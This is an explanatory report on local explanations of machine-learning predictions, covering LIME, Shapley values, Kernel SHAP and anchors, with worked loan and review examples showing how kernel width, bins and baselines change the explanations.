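# Local explanations of black-box predictions, and whether they help people act

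## Predictions, decisions and requests for an explanation

A local post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. For example, when a bank's model scores a loan application, the explanation might list a short employment record and low savings as the main reasons for a high estimated risk. Such explanations are now routine in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms reported already using AI. Of the respondents who used AI, 81% used some method of explaining it, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. Whether an explanation helps depends on what the reader is trying to do.

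### Models and explanations

The models in this report learn from past cases. Each case is a list of features, which are recorded facts such as a loan applicant's income, savings and the amount requested. A classifier assigns a case to a category, such as "will default" or "will repay", usually by calculating a probability for each. A regressor predicts a quantity, such as how much a customer will spend. Training adjusts the model until its outputs roughly match the known results of past cases. The finished model is a function f that turns a list of features x into an output f(x).

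A person can read some of these functions directly, and these are called interpretable models. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a small decision tree is a short series of tests. A neural network may carry out millions of multiplications for a single output, and nobody can follow them all, so such models are called black boxes. A simple model is also a black box if its owner keeps it secret, because outsiders can only feed in inputs and observe outputs.

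In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar distinguishes interpretability by design from post-hoc methods, which people apply after training without changing the model. He also distinguishes local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global ones, which describe how features affect predictions on average. The boundaries are blurry. For example, a linear regression with hundreds of features is too complex to understand as a whole, although each weight still has a clear meaning.

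One alternative is to use only interpretable models. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that these often perform about as well as opaque models on well-structured data with meaningful features. Organisations still choose black boxes, sometimes because they perform better on the data at hand and sometimes because a ready-made system is available or takes less work. For some tasks there may be little choice. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, give the example of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, where the vocabulary alone is too large for a short set of rules to cover. Explaining one prediction is far easier than explaining the whole model. It is easy to see, for instance, why "This is not bad" counts as positive. This makes local explanations appealing, but what holds for one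 sentence or one applicant may not hold for the next.

### From a prediction to a decision

A 30% chance of default is a prediction. If the model is accurate, about 30 of every 100 applicants with that score will fail to repay. Refusing the loan is a decision, and it depends on more than that number. A lender may refuse an applicant with this score even though repayment is more likely than default. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, stress that denying someone credit is not the same as saying that the person will default.

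The lender also needs to know what each kind of mistake costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. In a widely used set of German credit records, accepting a bad credit risk costs 5 units and refusing a good one costs 1. If p is the probability of default, the expected cost is 5p for granting the loan and 1 − p for refusing it. Refusal is cheaper when 5p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/6, or about 17%. For the applicant at 30%, the expected cost is 1.5 units for granting and 0.7 for refusing, so the lender refuses. If both mistakes cost 1 unit, the expected costs would be 0.3 and 0.7, and the same applicant would get the loan.

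The cut-off, or threshold, can matter a great deal. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, by the developers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates this on the German records, which cover 1,000 applicants with 20 features each. With the library's default threshold of 50%, the model's mistakes on applicants held back for testing cost 232 units. Lowering the threshold to 2% cut the cost to 134 without changing the scores. If the probabilities were accurate, the best threshold would be near 17%, so the much lower figure suggests that the model gave many bad risks a probability that was far too small. A lender should therefore hesitate to take such a model's "30%" literally.

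A lender can also change the interest rate instead of only granting or refusing a loan. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the path from data to result. In lending, the model takes the applicant's credit history and produces a risk score, which a threshold may turn into a label such as "high risk". Someone then decides whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The result is whether the borrower has defaulted two years later. Suppose the lender charges more, so that it forgoes 3 units instead of 1 when it turns away a customer who would repay. The break-even risk rises to 3/8, and the applicant at 30% is worth accepting. But a higher rate also means higher payments, which may push the borrower towards default, and a prediction learned from loans on the old terms does not account for that effect.

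Because so much lies between the score and the decision, an explanation of the score can misdescribe the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features, A1, A2 and A3, each equal to 1. The score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, which comes to 22, and the system acts whenever the score is at least 1. Shapley values, a common way of dividing a score among features, credit A3 with 10 of the 22 points and A1 and A2 with 6 each. Yet A3, the feature with the largest share, makes no difference to the decision, since setting it to zero leaves a score of 2 and the system still acts. Reversing the decision requires setting both A1 and A2 to zero.

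### Who wants an explanation

The decision maker is the person or organisation that acts on a prediction, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, point out that their interests can conflict. A lender may not want to supply information that would help an applicant fight a refusal, and companies have less incentive to build useful explanations for applicants than for their own staff. Developers, who build and maintain the model, have other purposes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, feature selection and better training data among them. Regulators are also an audience. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report in *Managing explanations* that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities.

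An explanation that satisfies one person can be useless to another. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that "income below average" may be enough for a manager reviewing a loan refusal, but not for an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan.

Liao and Varshney describe an attempt to collect the questions users ask. Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers, drew more than 50 questions about 16 applications from the interviews, and sorted them into nine categories. Some categories concern a single prediction: why the system gave this result, why it didn't give another, and what change to the input would produce a different one. Others concern the training data, the system's performance or the use of its output. All nine are about the AI system, and none covers what would change the event it predicts, although that may be what matters most to a borrower or a patient.

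### Three questions about one loan

For someone who has to act, there are three questions to keep apart:

- whether to rely on this prediction;
- what change of input would change the model's output;
- what action would change the outcome in the world.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a thesis on decision-making, uses the case of Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner whose application for a renovation loan fails. Mario wants to know why the lender refused and how to improve the chances of approval next time. An answer to the first question might be that the lender would have approved the loan if Mario's income had been $10,000 higher. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the result to differ. An answer to the second question recommends something Mario can do, such as accepting a longer repayment term. *A survey of algorithmic recourse*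 (2020) treats both answers as necessary for recourse, a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one.

"Improving the chances", however, could mean the chances of approval or the chances of repaying. Suppose the lender's model puts Mario's risk of default within two years at 30%, and the lender refuses anyone above 17%. Suppose also that an explanation names low savings and only eight months in his current job as the two main reasons.

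The first question is whether to rely on the prediction. The loan officer knows that Mario has worked at the same desk for twelve years, and that his employment record restarted when another company bought his employer. The main reason for the high score is therefore an error in the data, and the officer can justifiably disregard the 30% prediction. The officer knew where to look because of the explanation, but needed knowledge from outside the model to recognize the error.

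Suppose nobody notices the error, and Mario wants a different output from the model. With $10,000 more in savings, the score would drop to 14% and the lender would approve the loan. Mario could get this approval by borrowing the money from a brother for a week, but would be no better able to repay the bank.

Mario might make default less likely by spreading the repayments over more years, so that each one is easier to meet. But if financially weaker customers tended to choose long terms in the past, the model will have learned to associate long terms with default, and Mario's score might rise to 33% even though the loan had become safer. So the officer should discount the prediction. Mario could change the model's output by showing more savings, but a longer term would reduce his actual risk of default, and the lender's own system would count that against him.

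*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls the last two goals acceptance, a change in the model's prediction, and improvement, a change in the underlying state of the world. In its example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test only if a model classes them as unlikely to have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may suppress the symptoms and be admitted while still infected.

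Decision makers face the same difference. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because everyone knows what umbrellas do. A school that wants to prevent dropout can use a model to rank students by their risk of leaving, but the students at highest risk are not necessarily the ones whom extra advising would help most. To find those students, the school has to estimate how much the advising changes each student's risk, which is a causal question.

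### The promise of 2016

Much of the hope for local explanations goes back to LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model around it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use. A model can deserve general trust and still be wrong about a particular patient. A good reported score also does not guarantee that a model deserves general trust. Raji and colleagues recount that, in an outside test, a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition, missed 67% of the patients who had it.

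Ribeiro and colleagues offered explanations as a solution to both problems. For trust in a model, they proposed showing people a well-chosen set of explained predictions. If a patient's ID number appeared among the reasons for a diagnosis, for example, the developers would know that something had gone wrong in the data. For trust in a single prediction, they gave the example of a doctor whose model predicts flu. The explanation shows that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can compare these reasons with their medical knowledge and then accept or reject the prediction.

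The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the listed reasons match what the model does, and that the doctor knows something relevant to them, as the loan officer did in Mario's case, and uses it to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite earlier findings that explanations make people more willing to accept movie recommendations and the output of other automated systems. These findings offer limited support, because people who accept more advice across the board also accept more bad advice, which is known as over-reliance. Their own test of trust in single predictions used simulated users, while the people in their experiments judged whole models.

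The promise also covered only part of what people want to do. The flu explanation may help a doctor decide whether to believe the diagnosis, but it doesn't suggest a treatment, and stopping the sneezing would not cure the patient. In their position paper of the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues listed making explanations "actionable" among the open challenges, but they meant giving users ways to feed corrections back into the model. That is a developer's concern and would not have helped Mario much.

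People who use generative models, which produce text or images instead of a label or a number, may also want control over the output. Someone who dislikes a generated picture may have little use for an explanation of how it was made and simply want a way to get a different one.

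## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) typically produces explanations like the list of symptoms for and against a flu diagnosis. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only a model's outputs. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of one input, runs the black-box model on each copy, and fits a small linear model, called a local surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation.

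LIME relies on the fact that even a winding curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Similarly, a simple model may imitate a complicated one near a single input even if it would fail everywhere else. The main difficulty is deciding which inputs count as near.

### From a review to a list of weights

Suppose a model reads product reviews and returns the probability that a review is positive. LIME first describes the review in terms a person can follow, which Ribeiro and colleagues call an interpretable representation. For text, this is a row with one entry per distinct word, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original review is all ones. The model may work with long lists of numbers that encode the meanings of words, but the explanation mentions only the words. For images, software first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, and a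 0 means LIME has greyed out that patch. The representation limits what an explanation can express. For example, a list of patches can't show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint.

Next, LIME deletes words at random. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the standard software draws a number between one and the count of distinct words, with every number equally likely, and deletes that many of them. If "good" appears ten times and is selected, all ten copies disappear. By default the software produces 5,000 altered reviews, many of them only a few words long. The black-box model then scores each one. In 2016 this took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

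The altered copies do not count equally. Each gets a proximity weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy and D is the distance between them. The formula is called a kernel, and σ is its width. An unaltered copy has distance 0 and weight 1. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 2σ it is 0.02. For text, D is the cosine distance, which in this case equals 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept. Deleting half the words gives a distance of 0.29, and deleting all of them gives 1.

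LIME then looks for the simple model that best matches the black box on these weighted copies. Formally, the explanation of x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where "argmin" means the g that makes the bracket as small as possible. The black-box model is f, and G is the set of simple models allowed, normally linear ones. The term L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

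For each altered copy, z is the version given to the black box and z′ is the same copy as a row of ones and zeros. LIME squares the gap between the two models' outputs, multiplies it by the proximity weight and adds up the results, so a large error on a distant copy matters little. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more, which rules out longer explanations.

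Finding the best K words exactly would mean trying every possible set of K words, so LIME approximates. It first runs Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so drives many of them to exactly zero. It then keeps K words with nonzero weights. Because Lasso also shrinks the weights of these words, LIME refits them by least squares without the penalty, still using the proximity weights. The reader sees a short list of words, each with a positive or negative number.

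The same procedure works for regressors, since f only has to return a number. If a model predicts how much a customer will spend, the weights are amounts of money. A classifier has to supply a probability for the category in question, and LIME explains each category separately.

### A review containing "not" and "bad"

A small example shows how much the kernel matters. Suppose a review contains the words "not" and "bad", and the model gives these positive scores as LIME deletes one or both of them:

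| Words kept | Positive score |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 |

The model has evidently learned that "not bad" is praise. "Bad" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is there and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is missing.

A linear surrogate cannot represent that, because it has only one weight for each word and an intercept, which is its output when both words are removed. If all four versions count equally, the weight of "not" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it: (0.8 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3. For "bad", the same calculation gives 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, so the explanation implies that "bad" played no part in the prediction.

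Now suppose that the kernel gives the empty text so little weight that it drops out of the fit. A surrogate with three adjustable numbers can match the scores of the three remaining versions exactly. Each word's weight is then the amount the score falls when that word is deleted from the full review, which is 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". "Bad" now counts clearly in favour of a positive review.

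The choice between these answers depends on σ. Mardaoui and Garreau's description of the software implies a default width for text of about 0.35 in the notation used here. If each of the four versions enters the fit once, the results are:

| Width σ | Proximity weight, one word deleted | Proximity weight, both deleted | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
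| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and review, and the arithmetic is correct in each. The narrow kernel gives the effect of removing one word from this review, while the wide kernel gives a word's average effect over all four versions. Both are reasonable to ask for, but someone who sees only "not: 0.3, bad: 0" can't tell which one the software calculated.

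### Loan applications and other tables

Because an applicant's income can't be deleted the way a word can, the standard software uses bins for data in tables, as Garreau and von Luxburg describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). It divides each numerical feature into four bins that each hold a quarter of the reference data. To invent an applicant, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature and draws a value from within that bin. The row of ones and zeros records, for each feature, whether the invented applicant falls in the same bin as the real one.

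For Mario, the homeowner refused a renovation loan, the explanation would therefore give a range, such as "savings below $3,000". At least when the kernel is wide, the weight on that range is the average output for invented applicants in Mario's savings bin minus the average for those in the other three bins. A weight of 0.10 means that low savers score ten percentage points riskier on average. It doesn't measure how Mario's own score would change with another $10,000 in savings, because the averages don't hold Mario's other features fixed.

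Because LIME groups feature values into bins, two applicants who fall in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different scores. Nearly identical applicants may get quite different explanations if a bin boundary falls between them.

The kernel is also less local than the method's name suggests. For tables, its weights depend on the number of features on which an invented applicant falls in a different bin from the real one. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width in their formula as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75√d. An invented applicant who differs from Mario on every feature still has 51% of the weight of one who matches on all of them under the first width, and 41% under the second.

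### What the 2016 experiments tested

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained two kinds of interpretable model, logistic regressions and decision trees, that used at most ten words for any one review, so the right answers were known in advance. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of these words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method that deleted one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where a single deletion often doesn't change the prediction. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in small models. However, the measure does not show whether the weights have the right size or sign, and a model that uses ten words is much simpler than a large neural network.

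In the test with simulated users, the researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user judged each prediction by discounting the marked features in LIME's surrogate and checking whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME beat three alternatives on four types of model. But the simulated user already knew which features were bad and never made an arithmetic mistake, and we can't expect that of a doctor or a loan officer.

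The experiments with people began with a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94.0% of the test posts, partly because it relied on words unrelated to either subject. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand. It scored only 88.6% on the original test. They then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and on these new pages the second classifier did better, scoring 69.0% against 57.3% for the first.

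In each version of the experiment, 100 crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, for six documents with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, even though the worse classifier had the higher test score. They did better with LIME than with the one-word-at-a-time method, and better still when an algorithm picked documents whose explanations covered many important words without repeating each other.

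In another experiment, workers tried to repair the bad classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each looked at ten explained documents, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the new web pages clearly improved. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and with the better method of selecting documents, each chain of three workers removed about 200 words in total.

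In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the patches LIME highlighted in the same pictures, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures again without the patches, so part of the change may have come from being asked twice. Still, the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and the highlighted snow is hard to miss.

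Developers choose and repair models, and they can throw away one that relies on snow. A loan officer deciding one application usually has to use the bank's model.

### Where the fit goes wrong

LIME behaves well in the simplest cases. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a slightly simplified version for tables and proved that if the black-box model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's own slopes. They also tested LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. It gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 and the other eight roughly zero. This correctly identified the two features that mattered, although their weights should arguably have been the same size.

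Narrowing the kernel to 53% of its former width removed the second feature from the explanation, even though the function still depended on it exactly as much as on the first.

In the standard software, the number of bins can make a linear model's feature disappear from the explanation, but the width cannot. Garreau and von Luxburg give an example with data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With five bins, the average values in the bins are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. For a linear model, LIME's weight is the model's slope times the gap between the average of the case's own bin and the average of the other bins. If the case is in the middle bin, both averages are 0, so the weight is zero however steep the slope. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The gap for a case just above the middle is then 3.3, so the feature gets a nonzero weight again.

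For more complicated models, the width can even reverse an explanation. In one document, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.14 and positive above 0.28. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice as a matter of discussion. Users of a black-box model can't simply narrow the kernel where the model bends sharply, because they don't know where it bends.

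A second problem is that many of the altered inputs would never occur in practice. Nobody would write a review with two thirds of its words missing. In tabular data, LIME draws each feature separately, ignoring how features are related, so it may generate a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. The model was not trained on such applicants, so its scores for them are arbitrary. LIME treats these scores the same as sensible ones when it fits the surrogate.

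Random sampling adds noise, because two runs on the same input use different altered copies and may return different weights. According to *Green LIME*, this is the most frequent criticism of the method. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights for text settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the number their proof shows to be sufficient rises with the ninth power of the count of distinct words and becomes extremely large for narrow kernels. In practice, far fewer samples can be enough. In 100 runs on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, the default 5,000 samples gave weights close to the predicted ones for a simple decision rule. Users can check for noise by running LIME several times and comparing the weights, but agreement between runs rules out only noise, since with enough samples the kernel that gives "bad" a weight of zero will do so every time.

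Finally, the black-box model's behavior may change sharply even close to the input. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) give the example of a model that uses only its first and second features when the sixth is negative, and only its third and fourth when the sixth is positive. A lender's model might similarly have one formula for employees and another for the self-employed. The second formula is irrelevant to an employee, but its features can still receive weight in the employee's explanation, because some of the invented applicants will be self-employed and scored with that formula. Amoukou and Brunel find that both LIME and Shapley values have trouble identifying the features that matter locally in such a model.

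Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a model can be strongly nonlinear even near the prediction, and suggested measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user. In the "not" and "bad" example, the surrogate with equal weighting gives the full review 0.6 instead of the model's 0.8. It is also off by 0.2 on the other three versions, so a user who saw these errors would have reason to be suspicious. But narrowing the kernel reduces the weighted error almost to zero, even though the surrogate now gives the empty text −0.3, which is impossible for a probability. A good fit therefore shows only that the surrogate is accurate on the versions that the kernel weights heavily.

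These problems can arise even when everyone is honest. A model's owner can also deliberately cause explainers that rely on altered inputs to produce misleading explanations, so a reassuring explanation from an interested party is weak evidence.

### Repairs and replacements

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list 48 variants of LIME and sort the problems these address into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They could find no code for half of the methods they reviewed. Many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell which works best.

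One group of variants changes how the altered inputs are chosen. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) draws them from the neighbourhood of real training data. In one example, a neural network was trained on points along a spiral to predict the length of the spiral from its centre to a given point. At the top of a loop the curve runs sideways, so the length there should depend mainly on the horizontal position. LIME gave most of the weight to the vertical position, because it had sampled the empty space between the loops, where the network had no training data. MeLIME sampled along the spiral and gave the horizontal position more weight. It also reduces noise by adding samples in batches until the explanation stops changing. However, it needs data like those used in training, which an outsider may not have.

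Other papers replace the straight line with a more flexible model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses a nonlinear model and reports lower and steadier errors than LIME's for three types of classifier on diabetes and wine data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tries a tree-like model for the same purpose. A flexible surrogate could represent that "bad" helps only alongside "not", but the explanation would be more complicated, and a flexible enough surrogate would itself need explaining.

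*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the inventors of LIME, takes a different approach, starting from a mistake that LIME's readers are likely to make. In the explanation of a sentence containing "not bad", the word "not" has a positive weight. Because LIME doesn't indicate where its weights stop applying, a reader may conclude that the model always treats "not" as a good sign, and so wrongly predict how it will treat "not good".

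An anchor is an if-then rule that keeps a prediction nearly constant when the rest of the input changes. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model will predict "positive". An anchor must have a precision of at least 95%, meaning that when the method keeps the words in the rule and varies the rest, the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time. The method replaces words with similar ones of the same grammatical type rather than just deleting them, so the altered sentences read more naturally. It builds the rule one condition at a time, adding whichever condition raises the precision most, and selects for rules that apply to many inputs. In the user study published with the method, people with anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more accurately, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations.

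The Alan Turing Institute notes that the anchors method has to split continuous features into ranges, needs a lot of sampling, and may find no suitable rule where the model's behaviour is complex. The 95% also depends on how the method varies the rest of the input, so unrealistic variations remain a concern.

One of the published anchors comes from a model of loans on the Lending Club website. If the applicant's FICO score, a common American credit score, is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan. This rule is more useful than a list of weights to an applicant with a score of 620, who can learn from it that changing other details of the application will almost never help while the score stays that low. The applicant can't conclude from it that a score of 650 would be enough.

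## What Shapley values measure and what they cannot show

LIME's users have to choose a kernel width, and in the "not bad" example that choice determines whether the word "bad" gets a weight of 0.4 or zero. Shapley values seem to avoid such a choice. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among members who contributed unequally, and they are the only division with certain attractive properties. In machine learning, the features are the members and the model's output is the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned the idea into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP is by far the most widely used explanation method in science, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025).

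### Averaging over every order

Imagine adding the features of an input one at a time and running the model after each addition. When a feature joins, the output changes, but the size of the change depends on which features are already there. The Shapley value is the average change over every possible order. For feature j out of d features, it is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

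The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all d! orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding j.

The two words of the "not bad" review can be added in only two orders. The model scores the full review 0.8, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and the empty text 0.5.

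| Order of joining | Change when "not" joins | Change when "bad" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 |

So "not" gets 0.3 and "bad" gets 0, yet deleting "bad" from the review would halve its score, from 0.8 to 0.4. The model uses the word, but its Shapley value is zero because adding "bad" to the rest of the review raises the score by 0.4, adding it to an empty text lowers the score by 0.4, and the Shapley value averages the two. A reader of this review probably didn't have the comparison with an empty text in mind.

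LIME gave the same two numbers when all four versions counted equally. With three or more words the two calculations usually differ.

### The properties behind the formula

The argument for Shapley values rests on four properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the baseline output. Here, 0.3 + 0 = 0.8 − 0.5.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
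- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get the same attribution.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Only Shapley values have all four properties. Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list, which includes consistency. This means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall. They conclude that LIME with its usual kernel violates completeness, consistency or both.

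How much this proves depends on whether we want the properties. Completeness and dummy are easy to accept, but linearity is less obvious. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that game theorists have described it as a mathematical convenience. Linearity suits models that are sums. In a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the feature's weight times the distance of its value from its average.

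Shapley values are much less helpful when a model multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues show that if the features are independent and each has an average of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output whatever its value. For example, if three features have values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third. Yet adding 0.1 to the last feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 1%.

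### Kernel SHAP

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and with 20 features there are over a million sets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, is LIME's weighted regression with a different kernel and no penalty for complexity. If k of the d features are present in an altered copy, the copy's weight is

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. When k is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on the full input and on the empty one.

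For the review, the surrogate's intercept must therefore be 0.5 and its two weights must add up to 0.3. The two one-word versions count equally in the least-squares fit, which gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0, the same values as averaging over orders. The surrogate matches the model exactly on the full review and the empty text. But it scores "not" alone at 0.8 and "bad" alone at 0.5, both 0.4 too high.

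A SHAP explanation is local in the sense that it concerns one prediction, but Kernel SHAP's weights show that it does not describe only the model's behaviour near the input. With ten features, a copy of the input with one feature missing has a weight of 0.1. The weight drops to 0.0014 with five missing and returns to 0.1 with nine missing. LIME, by contrast, gives less weight to copies that are further from the original.

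Even the regression is too slow if it uses every set, so the software normally uses a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

### Compared with what?

The software treats a feature such as income as absent by replacing its value with one from a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common baselines, including all zeros, the average input, samples of training data and, for images, a blurred copy. If the baseline is a sample of past applicants, the attributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the sample's average score.

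The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose that Mario, the refused loan applicant, has $2,000 in savings, and that every extra $1,000 lowers his risk score by 1.6 percentage points. If the baseline is all applicants, who have $12,000 on average, his savings get an attribution of +16 points. If the baseline is other refused applicants, who have $1,000 on average, the attribution is −1.6 points. Saving another $1,000 would lower his score by 1.6 points whichever baseline is used.

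Users also have to decide where the replacement values come from when some features are already fixed. The marginal version, also called interventional, draws them from the data without regard to the fixed features:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the fixed values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal and conditional versions generally agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but assumed independence in order to compute it, so Kernel SHAP in effect uses the marginal one, as Kumar and colleagues explain. Researchers disagree about which version is standard. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the marginal version is more widely used because conditional distributions are hard to sample from, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*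 (2026) describes the conditional one as standard.

Each version has a serious drawback. The marginal version, like LIME, can produce impossible inputs. If a model's third feature is always the product of its first two, drawing the features separately breaks that relation. The explanation then depends on how the model handles kinds of input that were absent from its training data.

The conditional version can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that returns y² and ignores x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5. The output for that case is 25, about 22.5 above the average. Knowing that x is 5 is enough to identify the case, so the conditional version gives x and y 11.25 each. The marginal version gives x nothing and y the full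 22.5. With real data, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but the conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven as well.

Some auditors may want conditional attributions because they can give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. For example, if a lender's model uses postcodes that reveal applicants' ethnicity, conditional attributions can give ethnicity some credit. But the method then requires a second model of how all the features relate to each other, for up to 2^d sets of known features, where d is the number of features. Errors in this second model also affect the explanation.

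Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks, avoids sets of features altogether. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the model's slope along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Integrated gradients needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision-tree forests. Like marginal SHAP, it is complete and linear. With only one feature, both methods return f(x) − f(x′), averaged over the baselines x′ if there are several.

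### One attribution, three behaviours

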